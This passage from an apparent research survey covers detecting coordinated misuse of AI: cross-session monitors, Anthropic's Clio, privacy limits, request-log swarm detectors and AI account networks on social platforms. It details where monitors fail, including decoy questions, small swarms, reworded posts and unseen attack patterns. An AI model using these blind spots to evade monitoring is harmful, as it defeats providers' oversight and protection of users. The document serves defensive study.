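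A few similar-looking questions with different aims threatened the improvement more than a large volume of unrelated traffic did. In a collection with 50,000 real user queries, the closest match to a test question came from the same task 95.7% of the time. Adding questions from 24 other tasks lowered this to 91.0%. When Liao and colleagues instead added five similar-looking questions with different aims for each test question, it fell to 77.2%.

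Questions from harmful tasks were even harder to match. With both kinds of extra questions present, the five embedding models found a correct closest match for only 51–62% of harmful test questions, compared with 88–96% of harmless ones. A monitor that relied on the closest match could easily group a suspicious question with one from an unrelated user.

Grouping sessions correctly isn't enough to identify their purpose. In another test, Liao and colleagues gave a language model a question together with five others and asked whether the underlying task was harmful. The language model recognised 74.1% of the harmful cases when their embedding model had chosen the five other questions, and 76.8% when all five were guaranteed to come from the same task. Most of the misses in this test therefore came from judging purpose rather than from grouping.

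A larger language model was more cautious. Given the five correctly grouped questions, it was right 99.1% of the time when it called a task harmful, but it recognised only 62.3% of the harmful tasks. The bank of questions came from an attack dataset, so grouping was probably easier than it would be on a busy service. But the result separates a monitor's ability to find sessions that belong together from its ability to work out what they were for, which a single detection rate combines.

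Khilar found a particularly clear case in which the pattern doesn't reveal the purpose. The monitor was meant to detect *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a smaller model. But it raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks in which a harmless group spread a standard set of maths questions over three or ten accounts, as often as it did for distillation. A customer testing the model may send the same questions as a competitor copying it, and the customer's accounts really are coordinated.

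This limits any monitor that uses only the requests. Suppose harmless groups that look exactly like a campaign appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of campaigns. Since it can't tell the two apart, it will also raise an alarm for a share $d$ of the harmless groups. If the provider allows false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$d\pi \leq \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

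With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 10\%$, no such monitor can catch more than 10% of these campaigns. More computing power or a better language model wouldn't change this limit. The provider would need another kind of evidence, such as who controls the accounts.

The cross-session monitor's judge reads the text, which gives it an advantage over a purely statistical test. It might notice that one session uses a file another produced, as may have happened in the GTG-1002 campaign, while clustering alone shows only similarity. But the judge sees only shortened versions of the most suspicious texts, so a large, mostly innocent cluster could look much worse than it is.

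### Clio, a system that groups conversations by topic

Anthropic has used a related method on real traffic since at least 2024. Its Clio system has a language model summarise each conversation, for example by describing the task the user wanted done. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into clusters with *k-means*, a method that moves a fixed number of centres until each is the average of the items closest to it. Another model gives each cluster a title and a short description. Clio groups the clusters into broader categories so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something specific.

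In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio surveys a large sample and helps people find patterns they may not have thought to look for. Unlike the cross-session monitor, it isn't built to judge a request as it arrives.

The monitor has found groups of accounts that were probably acting together. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded they were coordinated, and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated, since it doesn't generally remove an account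 for one such violation.

In both cases, the cluster led authorised staff to review the conversations and the accounts before Anthropic acted. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. They also acknowledge that Clio can't establish a user's intentions. Clio is also poorly suited to rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

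Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour, and the model tends to name a problem even when it is minor. Legal guidance, for example, can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". K-means can also split one topic between several clusters or group different activities together. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, so whether two accounts end up in the same cluster can depend partly on chance.

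### The privacy cost of pooling records

A provider can compare sessions only if it keeps them for long enough. Anthropic says it temporarily keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models partly because some patterns of misuse appear only across many requests. The change affects organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. Anthropic normally deletes the records after 30 days, though it can keep flagged ones for longer, and it logs every time a member of staff looks at them.

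False positives therefore affect privacy as well as access. Anthropic's general policy on violations allows it to keep flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. If a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1.47% triggered such a policy, about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations could be kept long after the rest were deleted.

The cross-session monitor could reduce the amount of data a provider keeps, because it needs only the centres of the clusters and a limited number of suspicious entries, not the full text of every session. But some of those entries are likely to be sensitive, and some will belong to innocent people. Pooling also means that strangers' questions can influence how a provider treats someone's request. Liao and colleagues warn that a system could block a harmless user after combining unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful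 plan.

Clio shows how a provider can protect privacy while studying groups, and what the provider loses by doing so. The research version has four protections. Clio leaves private information out of its summaries, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, leaves private information out of the cluster descriptions, and uses a model to remove any description that still contains some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no clusters that revealed private data.

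Discarding small clusters protects individuals but would also discard a small swarm, so for safety work Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, though only a small number of staff have access. Clio's strongest privacy claims therefore don't apply to the version that Anthropic uses to catch coordinated accounts.

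The research version can still reveal that a kind of misuse exists. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude conversations through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers saw only cluster descriptions and totals, and Anthropic passes any signs of misuse to its safety team in the same form. From these, the team could learn what to investigate, but not which accounts are involved.

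Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained wording from the tool. This is harmless to most users, but it shows that a cluster can form around software that unrelated people share, much as CyberStrikeAI's report format could appear on unrelated servers. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially, which would make small groups even harder to see in the research version.

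*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats, that Clio's layers of protection can fail together and reveal private information. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described further protections it was exploring, but considers this type of attack impractical against its published research data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the 2026 audit assumed too weak an attacker. The audit's two weeks of unsuccessful attempts are reasonable evidence that a competent outsider can't easily identify people from the published clusters, but they can't rule out attacks that the audit didn't test.

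### What a formal guarantee would allow

Clio's protections are *heuristic*, meaning they seem to work in tests but have no mathematical guarantee, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out. *Urania* (2025) proposes a way to summarise conversations with such a guarantee, partly by using only keywords that several conversations share.

The guarantee is called *differential privacy*. Let $D$ be a set of records and $D'$ the same set without one account. A system $M$, which adds some randomness to its results, satisfies the guarantee if, for every set of possible results $S$,

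$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S),$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The smaller the number $\varepsilon$, the less anybody can learn about whether the account was there. The guarantee has to cover all of an account's conversations together, because somebody who has many can affect the results in many places.

A strict guarantee would also hide small swarms. Adding $k$ accounts can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the system raises a false alarm 1% of the time. For a swarm of five accounts, that limit is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so the system can detect the swarm at most about 1.65% of the time. For fifty accounts, the limit is about 148, and the guarantee no longer prevents reliable detection.

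A provider could choose a larger $\varepsilon$ to make smaller groups visible, but each person's records would then have weaker protection. Formally private summaries may therefore be useful for noticing that thousands of accounts have started doing something new. To find five accounts that are working together and determine which ones they are, a person or program has to use records that can identify them.

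## A service that sees only the requests it receives

A model provider can compare accounts because it holds their prompts. A website that agents visit has only its own log, which records the time of each request, the identity that sent it, what was requested and how the server replied. If a hundred visitors look up three records each, the log contains 300 ordinary entries, whether or not somebody divided the records among them.

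*SwarmReconGuard* tests whether a service can recognise such a group from its log. Researchers at the University of Klagenfurt built an imitation of a city's online service inside a closed network. The service revealed slightly more than it needed to. For example, its replies showed which ticket numbers existed, and a diagnostic page displayed details of the underlying system. In the attack runs, clients gathered this information by making three valid requests each. The detectors had no access to the clients' instructions or messages, or to labels showing which clients were attackers.

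The clients were scripts rather than language models. This let the researchers run up to 10,000 at once and repeat every condition exactly, but real agents might behave less regularly, or share behaviour that comes from a common model. The results apply to patterns of requests, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for AI agents.

### Eleven kinds of traffic

In the four kinds of innocent traffic, clients returned to popular records, used the diagnostic page for legitimate reasons, browsed widely, or worked through records in bulk. The last two make the test harder because they look a lot like information gathering.

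The other seven kinds counted as attacks. The researchers fitted their detectors on two of them and held back the other five for the test. Those five varied the pace, the mix of pages or the make-up of the crowd. In one, only a fifth of the clients were attackers.

The researchers ran each kind of traffic ten times at each of four group sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 identities). There were 440 runs, including 280 attacks, and 3,666,300 requests in total. The overall percentages count every run equally, so a run with 30 requests has as much weight as one with 30,000, and the largest groups make up a quarter of the runs even though they sent 90% of the requests.

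Not every "attack" in this test is coordinated. In one of the two fitted patterns, the clients explore the service independently, so they aren't a swarm if a swarm's members must depend on one another. The best detector caught every run of both fitted patterns. It had learned to recognise systematic exploration. That ability is useful to a service, but the result doesn't show that the detector could tell coordinated clients from independent ones.

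### How much a group learns together

To measure what a group has learned, the researchers used *collective coverage*, the share of the service's records that at least one client has requested. If $\Phi(q_j)$ is the record that request $q_j$ reveals and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all records, then coverage at time $t$ is

$$C(t) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{j \le t} \Phi(q_j)\right|}{|\mathcal{S}|}.$$

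Suppose a service has 1,000 records and 200 clients each request three. If they all want the same 20 popular records, they cover 2% of the total. If each client picks records at random, some requests overlap and they cover about 45%. If somebody has divided the records among the clients so that no two request the same one, they cover 60%. Independent random choice doesn't explain the gap between 45% and 60%, so the gap indicates coordination. But a service can calculate the 45% baseline only if it knows how independent visitors would choose, and real visitors rarely choose at random.

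In *Coordinated Scan Detection*, Gates used the same idea to recognise port scans, in which someone checks which machines on a network are running a particular service. Several computers can share a scan, each checking part of the network. Gates's program looks for a set of small scans that together cover a large stretch of the network with little overlap. The two distributed scanning tools that Gates examined produced no overlap.

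Other researchers had tried grouping scans by similarity. According to Gates, one such system also grouped events that had nothing to do with a coordinated scan, including some caused by misconfigured machines. Looking for parts that fit together avoids some of these mistakes because it starts from what the group would want. But the program needs a starting list of suspicious scans, so it can't find a group whose members each look innocent.

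### The limit on any detector

Some groups are impossible to recognise from a log, however good the detector. Let $P_A$ be the probability distribution of complete logs that coordinated groups produce, and $P_B$ the distribution for innocent traffic. A detector flags some set of logs $F$ and lets the rest through. If half of all logs come from coordinated groups, the share that the detector judges correctly is

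$$\tfrac12 P_A(F) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - P_B(F)\bigr) = \tfrac12\bigl(1 + P_A(F) - P_B(F)\bigr).$$

The best detector chooses $F$ to make $P_A(F) - P_B(F)$ as large as possible. The largest possible value of this difference is the *total variation distance*, or TV, between the two distributions. The best possible accuracy is therefore

$$\text{Acc}^* = \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}.$$

If coordinated and innocent groups produce exactly the same distribution of logs, TV is 0 and no detector can be right more than 50% of the time. If the only difference is that 60% of coordinated groups explore the service broadly, compared with 40% of innocent groups, TV is 0.2. The best detector then flags every broad log and is right 60% of the time.

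By the same reasoning, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a service that accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent logs can catch at most 21% of coordinated groups.

A longer log can raise the limit on the service's accuracy. If the service gets 25 independent observations, each pointing to the right answer 60% of the time, and goes with the majority, it will be right about 85% of the time. But this works only if the distribution of each observation differs a little between the two kinds of traffic. If the complete logs have the same distribution for both kinds, collecting a longer log doesn't help.

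### Likelihood ratios and accumulated evidence

The researchers divided each log into short windows, usually of up to 64 requests, and described each window with a few numbers, such as how many of the requested records were new and how evenly the requests were spaced. They then fitted one statistical model to innocent windows and another to windows from the two known attack patterns. For a window with features $x$, the detector takes the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier to compare servers:

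$$\Lambda(x) = \log p_A(x) - \log p_B(x).$$

A positive score points to the known attacks and a negative one to innocent traffic. For example, a feature found in 30% of attack windows and 10% of innocent ones scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

One such window proves little, but several in a row are harder to dismiss. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the scores and never lets it fall below zero:

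$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \Lambda_t).$$

Suppose the service raises an alarm when the total passes 2.5, and six windows arrive with these scores.

| Window | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The alarm goes off at the sixth window, although no single score comes close to 2.5. Without the floor at zero, a quiet month could leave the total so far below zero that an attack would have to continue for a long time just to bring it back to zero.

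A lower threshold detects attacks sooner but raises more false alarms. Javed and Paxson used CUSUM in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013) to look for groups of computers that each made only a few attempts to guess passwords at a US national laboratory. They counted the failed logins in every batch of 100. Legitimate users failed about seven times per batch, so the program subtracted 12 from each count and added up what remained. They calculated these averages for an attack that adds ten failures per batch.

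| Alarm threshold | Batches between false alarms | Batches needed to notice the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

Each increase of ten in the threshold delays detection by two batches but makes false alarms about 26 times rarer.

These averages assume that the model of innocent failures is right. Javed and Paxson chose a threshold of 20 and expected 16 false alarms in eight years, which appears to be a mistake. At about five batches a day, one false alarm per 3,720 batches is one every two years, or about four in eight years. The detector raised 12 when they ran it on data with the attacks removed. The model may have treated successive batches as more independent than they were.

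The method still did well on the laboratory's real traffic. It flagged 99 periods as distributed attacks, and Javed and Paxson judged nine of these to be false alarms. They don't know how many attacks it missed, because nobody had a full list. Their task was easier than the Klagenfurt test in one respect, since password guessers fail far more often than legitimate users, while every request in the Klagenfurt test was valid.

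### Patterns the detectors had not seen

The Klagenfurt researchers set their thresholds using 299 separate innocent logs, aiming for a false-positive rate of about 1%. Their results on attacks follow.

| Detector | Caught, fitted patterns (80 runs) | Caught, new patterns (200 runs) | False-positive rate (160 innocent runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Hand-weighted score | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.625% |
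| CUSUM | 75.0% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The likelihood-ratio detector was perfect on the patterns it had been fitted to but missed 194 of the 200 runs with new patterns. Testing it only on the fitted patterns could have made the problem look solved.

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and a new pattern may fit neither. If a single feature averages 0 in innocent traffic and 4 in the known attacks, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the log of the ratio is $4x - 8$, where $x$ is the feature's value. A new attack with a value of 1.5 scores −2, so it looks innocent. One with a value of −3 scores −20, so it looks exceptionally innocent, even though innocent traffic would almost never produce such a value.

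A detector that measured only the distance from normal traffic would flag the −3, but it would also flag every harmless novelty, such as a new app that queries the service in an unusual order. The researchers also tried detectors of this kind, but none solved the problem of new patterns.

Given one run with a new attack pattern and one innocent run, the likelihood-ratio score ranked the attack higher about 75% of the time. But a service needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and nearly all the new attacks scored below one strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

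CUSUM did better with new patterns because many slightly suspicious windows can add up to an alarm, but it still missed four out of five. The 200 runs are repetitions of five scripts, so they are better evidence about those five patterns than about the variety of things a real group might do.

### Why a larger group isn't always easier to detect

The hybrid CUSUM, which adds up a mixture of three kinds of evidence, got better at noticing groups as their size rose from 100 to 10,000, but the plain version didn't improve steadily. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in *SwarmReconGuard*.

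| Identities | CUSUM, fitted patterns (20 runs) | CUSUM, new patterns (50 runs) | Hybrid CUSUM, all patterns (70 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

CUSUM detected 75% of the fitted patterns, missing only those in the smallest groups. A group of ten clients sends only 30 requests, which fill about two windows, so CUSUM has little to add up. The likelihood-ratio detector needed only one suspicious window and caught these small groups too.

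The fall from 17 to 4 among new patterns is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that detection depends on how the pattern of requests interacts with the windows and the threshold. One possible reason is that a larger crowd also changes what innocent traffic looks like.

The hybrid CUSUM detected new patterns at a higher rate at the largest size than it did overall. Only 20 runs at that size had fitted patterns, so at least 40 of its 60 detections were of new patterns, which is at least 80% of the new-pattern runs. It raised no false alarms there, but with only 40 innocent runs the true rate could still be several per cent. It was slow, with a median delay of about 36 seconds, compared with about one second for plain CUSUM.

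Every client in this test sends exactly three requests, so the amount of evidence depends only on group size. A real group of ten agents might run for weeks and leave a much longer log. The safest conclusion is therefore that a detector needs many requests, whether they come from many clients or a few persistent ones.

### Why the graph features failed

A natural way to look for a group is to draw a graph connecting each client to the parts of the service it visited. Clients that specialise in different parts should form a pattern that independent visitors don't. The researchers included features of this graph in a detector that averaged three signals, then removed the signals one at a time.

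| Version of the averaged detector | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 8.2% | 0% |
| Without the graph features | 28.9% | 0.625% |
| Without the likelihood ratio | 7.9% | 0% |
| Without the hand-weighted score | 1.4% | 0% |

Removing the graph features more than tripled the detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that the features they chose failed, but they don't rule out better ones. They also write that performance collapsed without the likelihood ratio, but the table shows hardly any change. Most of the useful evidence came from the hand-weighted score.

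The design gave the graph few connections. A client that sends three requests connects to at most three records. In a crowd of 10,000, most clients probably appear only once in a window of 64 requests, which makes it hard to recognise a specialist.

Javed and Paxson had more success with a graph at the national laboratory. They connected computers to the usernames or servers they had tried over the whole attack, rather than a short window, and looked for computers that shared the same targets. Gates looks for sources with little overlap instead, because scanning is a different task from guessing passwords. One visit is enough to find out whether a machine is running a service, so a second scanner that checks it wastes effort. Guessing a password takes many attempts on the same account, so computers that share the job keep returning to the same targets. Either high or low overlap can therefore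 indicate a team, and an analyst has to guess what the group is trying to do before knowing which to look for.

### What an alarm is worth

A detector's *precision* is the share of its alarms that are real. The researchers report a precision of 98.1% for CUSUM, which raised 103 alarms, 101 of them in attack runs. That sounds trustworthy, but it depends on the unusual mix of traffic in the laboratory, where 280 of 440 runs were attacks. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all logs, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

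$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

CUSUM caught 36.1% of attacks overall, with a false-positive rate of 1.25%. The same detector would perform very differently on services with fewer attacks.

| Share of logs that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 280 in 440 (the laboratory) | 98.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% |

In the last row, somebody would have to investigate about 35 innocent crowds for every real group.

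The estimate is also uncertain, because the false-positive rate comes from two alarms in 160 innocent runs. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4.4%. At one attack per thousand logs, that range means roughly 1% to 10% of alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at that frequency, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.036%, or one innocent log in 2,800, with no drop in the detection rate. A laboratory would need thousands of innocent logs to show that a detector's false-positive rate was this low. The researchers set their thresholds using 299 logs, which are too few to measure rates below about 0.33%.

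Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low rate of false alarms as well as a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his paper and finds that the field still has no clear understanding of how low the false alarm rate must be. It recommends that researchers study false alarms as closely as the attacks that detectors catch.

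The detector at the national laboratory shows that good precision is possible on real traffic. About 91% of the periods it flagged contained real attacks, partly because attacks there were frequent (roughly one a month) and partly because the threshold was strict. People also checked the flagged periods by hand, which was practical because there were so few.

Even when an alarm is correct, the service still has to decide which clients belong to the group. In the pattern where a fifth of the clients are attackers, blocking everyone in a flagged crowd of 10,000 would shut out 8,000 innocent clients. The laboratory test also made detection easier by marking where each run began and ended. A real service receives one continuous stream of requests, in which an attack may start on a busy afternoon and finish a week later.

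### What context could add

When coordinated and innocent visitors send requests that look the same, a service can improve its chances only by learning something else about the visitors or revealing less to them.

A service can use past behaviour as context. Before deciding which computers had taken part in an attack, Javed and Paxson excluded any pair of user and computer with an earlier successful login, since someone who has the password doesn't need to guess it. On days with an attack, this removed about 100 pairs on average. Over eight years, they mistook 37 innocent computers for attackers, compared with 9,306 that they identified as taking part. A public website has less history to use, because many of its visitors are new.

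The researchers also compared the laboratory's records with those of other sites. About half of the large attacks were part of wider campaigns, and on average around 70% of the attacking computers appeared at more than one site in the same period. Other attacks targeted only the laboratory. This comparison gives a hint about the attackers' purpose that no single site could get from its own log, because the same failed logins could come from someone who wants to break into this laboratory or from someone who will take any server with a weak password.

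A service can also look at how visitors connect and behave. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with human users and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a website security company, detected one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines signals from several layers of a connection. Each of the ordinary web crawlers it tested, which aren't AI agents, opened encrypted connections the same way in all 30 of its sessions.

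These fingerprints could show that 500 visitors use the same software, but a popular agent, like a public hacking tool, can have many unrelated users.

Authorisation tied to a task would provide more direct evidence. Someone with a building application could receive a digital pass, valid for a few days, that opens the records connected with that application. Normal visitors would have little reason to request anything else, so a request outside the pass would stand out. A group that wanted all the records would need a separate reason for each part.

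The total variation (TV) limit shows how this could help. As an invented example, suppose the requests alone have a TV of 0, but the service also learns that 45% of coordinated groups ask for something outside their stated task, compared with 5% of innocent crowds. TV is then at least 0.4, and the best possible accuracy rises from 50% to at least 70%. *SwarmReconGuard* recommends such measures but doesn't test any of them.

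Passes also have drawbacks. Journalists and researchers often have good reasons to read widely, and a public service may not want to ask citizens why they are looking at public records. Somebody must also decide which stated tasks to believe, as with agents that declare who they work for. If every member of a group has a genuine task, all their passes will be valid, but the service still won't know what somebody does with the combined results.

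A service can reveal less without having to recognise anyone. It could remove unnecessary details from its diagnostic page, or give the same reply whether a ticket doesn't exist or the visitor isn't allowed to see it. It could also limit how much it reveals each day to all visitors combined. This would slow down a group that no detector could recognise, but on a busy day it would also turn away ordinary visitors.

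## Networks of AI accounts on social platforms

Outsiders can learn more from a social platform than from a website's request log, because anyone can read what the accounts post. They can't see who runs each account or what instructions an AI account has received. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), an essay published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm by five features. Outsiders can test some of these features much better than others.

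| Feature | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Whether an account keeps the same name, biography and opinions | Whether the same agent ran it throughout |
| Shared objectives, with varied tone and content | Whether accounts promote the same things more often than independent users would | The objective itself |
| Adaptation in real time | Whether posts change after a burst of likes or a new platform rule | Whether software or a person made the change |
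| Little human oversight | Almost nothing | Who approves the posts |
| Ability to work on several platforms | Whether the same claims appear on each | Whether one operator controls the accounts |

None of the five features is malicious in itself. Openly labelled AI assistants that one company runs on several sites could have all five, so an observer has to establish deception or harm separately. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring each feature on a scale, partly because many campaigns mix agents with human strategists, local-language specialists and influencers.

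Researchers studied similar networks before AI agents ran them. In *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, accounts work together while misleading people about who is behind them. Most methods for finding such accounts test for the second feature in the table.

### Counting coincidences

*Setting the clock* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a set of accounts and link any two that share the same item, such as a web address, post or hashtag, often only if they share it within a short time of each other. They then remove weak links and use a program to look for groups of accounts with many links among them.

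Studies use different cut-offs for linking accounts. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) drops pairs of accounts that coincided only once. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), a study of TikTok, tried several minimum numbers of shared actions, and time limits of one, two and five minutes. The short limits missed parts of some groups and also let in coincidences, because two accounts can easily do something common within a minute of each other by chance.

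A *null model* gives a better basis for a cut-off by estimating how often independent accounts would coincide. Suppose 1,000 links about an election are circulating, and two accounts each share 50 of them. If both choose at random, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{1{,}000} = 2.5.$$

The probability of an overlap of 12 or more would then be about two in a million. Such an overlap is strong evidence about a pair that someone already suspected, but 2,000 accounts form about two million pairs, so roughly four pairs would reach 12 by chance.

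Real users don't choose links at random. If two accounts each choose 50 links, 40 from the same 100 popular ones and 10 from the other 900, the expected overlap is $40 \times 40/100 + 10 \times 10/900$, or about 16. An overlap of 12 is then lower than expected and doesn't suggest that the accounts are coordinated.

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both the popularity of items and the activity of accounts. The method simulates accounts that are as active as the real ones but draw items at random in proportion to their popularity, then checks how often a simulated pair is at least as similar as the real pair. In data from a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce similarity at least this high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but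 more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

Researchers often compare detectors by their *AUC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best version of Silva and colleagues' detector averaged about 0.75 over nine campaigns that platforms had identified, but its scores ranged from 1.00 on a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's. They excluded accounts with too little activity to judge, which removed about half of the campaign accounts. In another Iranian campaign, only 227 of 2,519 accounts remained.

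### What counts as chance

Evidence from timing also needs a null model. If two accounts share 12 links and each independently posts every link at a random time on the same day, the expected number posted within five minutes of each other is about 0.08, so three such coincidences would be remarkable. If both accounts instead post at random times within an hour of each link's appearance, the expected number is about 2, and three would be ordinary.

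*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four null models of timing, including one that treats every moment as equally likely, one that allows for the hours when each account is usually active, and one that allows for how quickly everyone shared the item. The choice of model changed the paper's conclusions about whether most kinds of coordination were detectable. Choosing a model is the earlier problem of deciding what belongs in the shared context $C$, which the data alone can't settle.

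They also calculate how strong the evidence must be. Each pair of accounts gets a score of $-\ln p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that chance would bring their actions at least as close together in time. Independent pairs average 0. In a large population of $n$ accounts, an exhaustive search can detect that a coordinated group of $k$ accounts is present if pairs within the group average more than

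$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/k)}{k-1}}.$$

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 10 needs an average of about 1.75, while a group of 100 needs only 0.43. Nobody could run this search on a real platform, because it tries every possible group, and faster methods may need stronger evidence. Combining different kinds of action lowers the threshold, and four independent kinds of equal strength halve it.

A tightly linked group isn't necessarily coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues found that their search programs returned groups with a statistically significant density of links even when the programs had failed to find the campaign.

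### When every account uses its own words

Older campaigns often posted the same text from many accounts. A language model can easily write a different version for each account, so a program that searches for identical text will find nothing. Comparing individual words still works after some rewording, especially if every version repeats an unusual name. Embeddings, which represent meaning, can match two posts that share no words.

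For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected about a million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging platform Telegram and inserted fictional campaigns written by a language model into their copy of the data. Most campaigns had ten channels, which also published ordinary posts as cover. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each one.

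| Detector looks for | AUC when the signal is strong | AUC when it is weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| The same link | 1.00 (shared link) | 0.48–0.51 (no link) |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (over six hours) |
| Similar words | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.63–0.98 (reworded posts) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day) |

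Similarity in meaning was by far the most reliable signal, and it worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Despite AUCs of 0.87 and 0.94 for quiet campaigns, on average at most one of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The others mostly resembled each other because they relayed the same sources.

To catch 80% of the channels in the harder quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the 195 ordinary channels, or about 32 false alarms for eight correct ones. The errors were also uneven across groups. The detector flagged about 30% of the channels that the researchers labelled "alternative geopolitics", 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. The word-based detector, by contrast, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. Only eight channels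 were Israeli, so the rates for them are rough, but a platform that acted on such alarms could silence one side of an argument more than the other.

The researchers then placed campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram where language models wrote all the posts, and every detector failed. When set to catch 80% of the campaign, the meaning-based detector also flagged more than half of the ordinary channels. By its measure, the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, because they all used one model and reacted to the same news. Posts on real platforms may also become more alike as more people use AI to write them.

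Some simulated channels also adopted the campaign's claims after reading them, and the detector flagged several of these as members. Their posts did depend on the campaign's, but adopting a claim doesn't necessarily make a channel part of the operation that spread it. Distinguishing these channels from members would take evidence of who influenced whom and of how each channel behaved before the campaign. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for other patterns that can persist when the wording varies, such as a division of roles or changes of approach after feedback.

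### What agents do when they know their teammates

The Telegram campaigns followed a script. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, presented at the Web Conference in April 2026, Orlando, Ye and colleagues instead let AI agents choose their own actions on a simulated platform similar to Twitter. In the main experiment, 50 agents interacted for 50 rounds. Some played campaign operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the rest played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's views.

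The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they shared a goal but didn't know who else was working on it. In the second, they also received their teammates' names. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds, and an orchestrator sent them the five most popular suggestions as a joint plan. The researchers ran each condition ten times and averaged the results.

| Measure within the group | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
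|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density: share of possible links that exist | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering: how often an agent's contacts are linked to each other | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity: share of links that run both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
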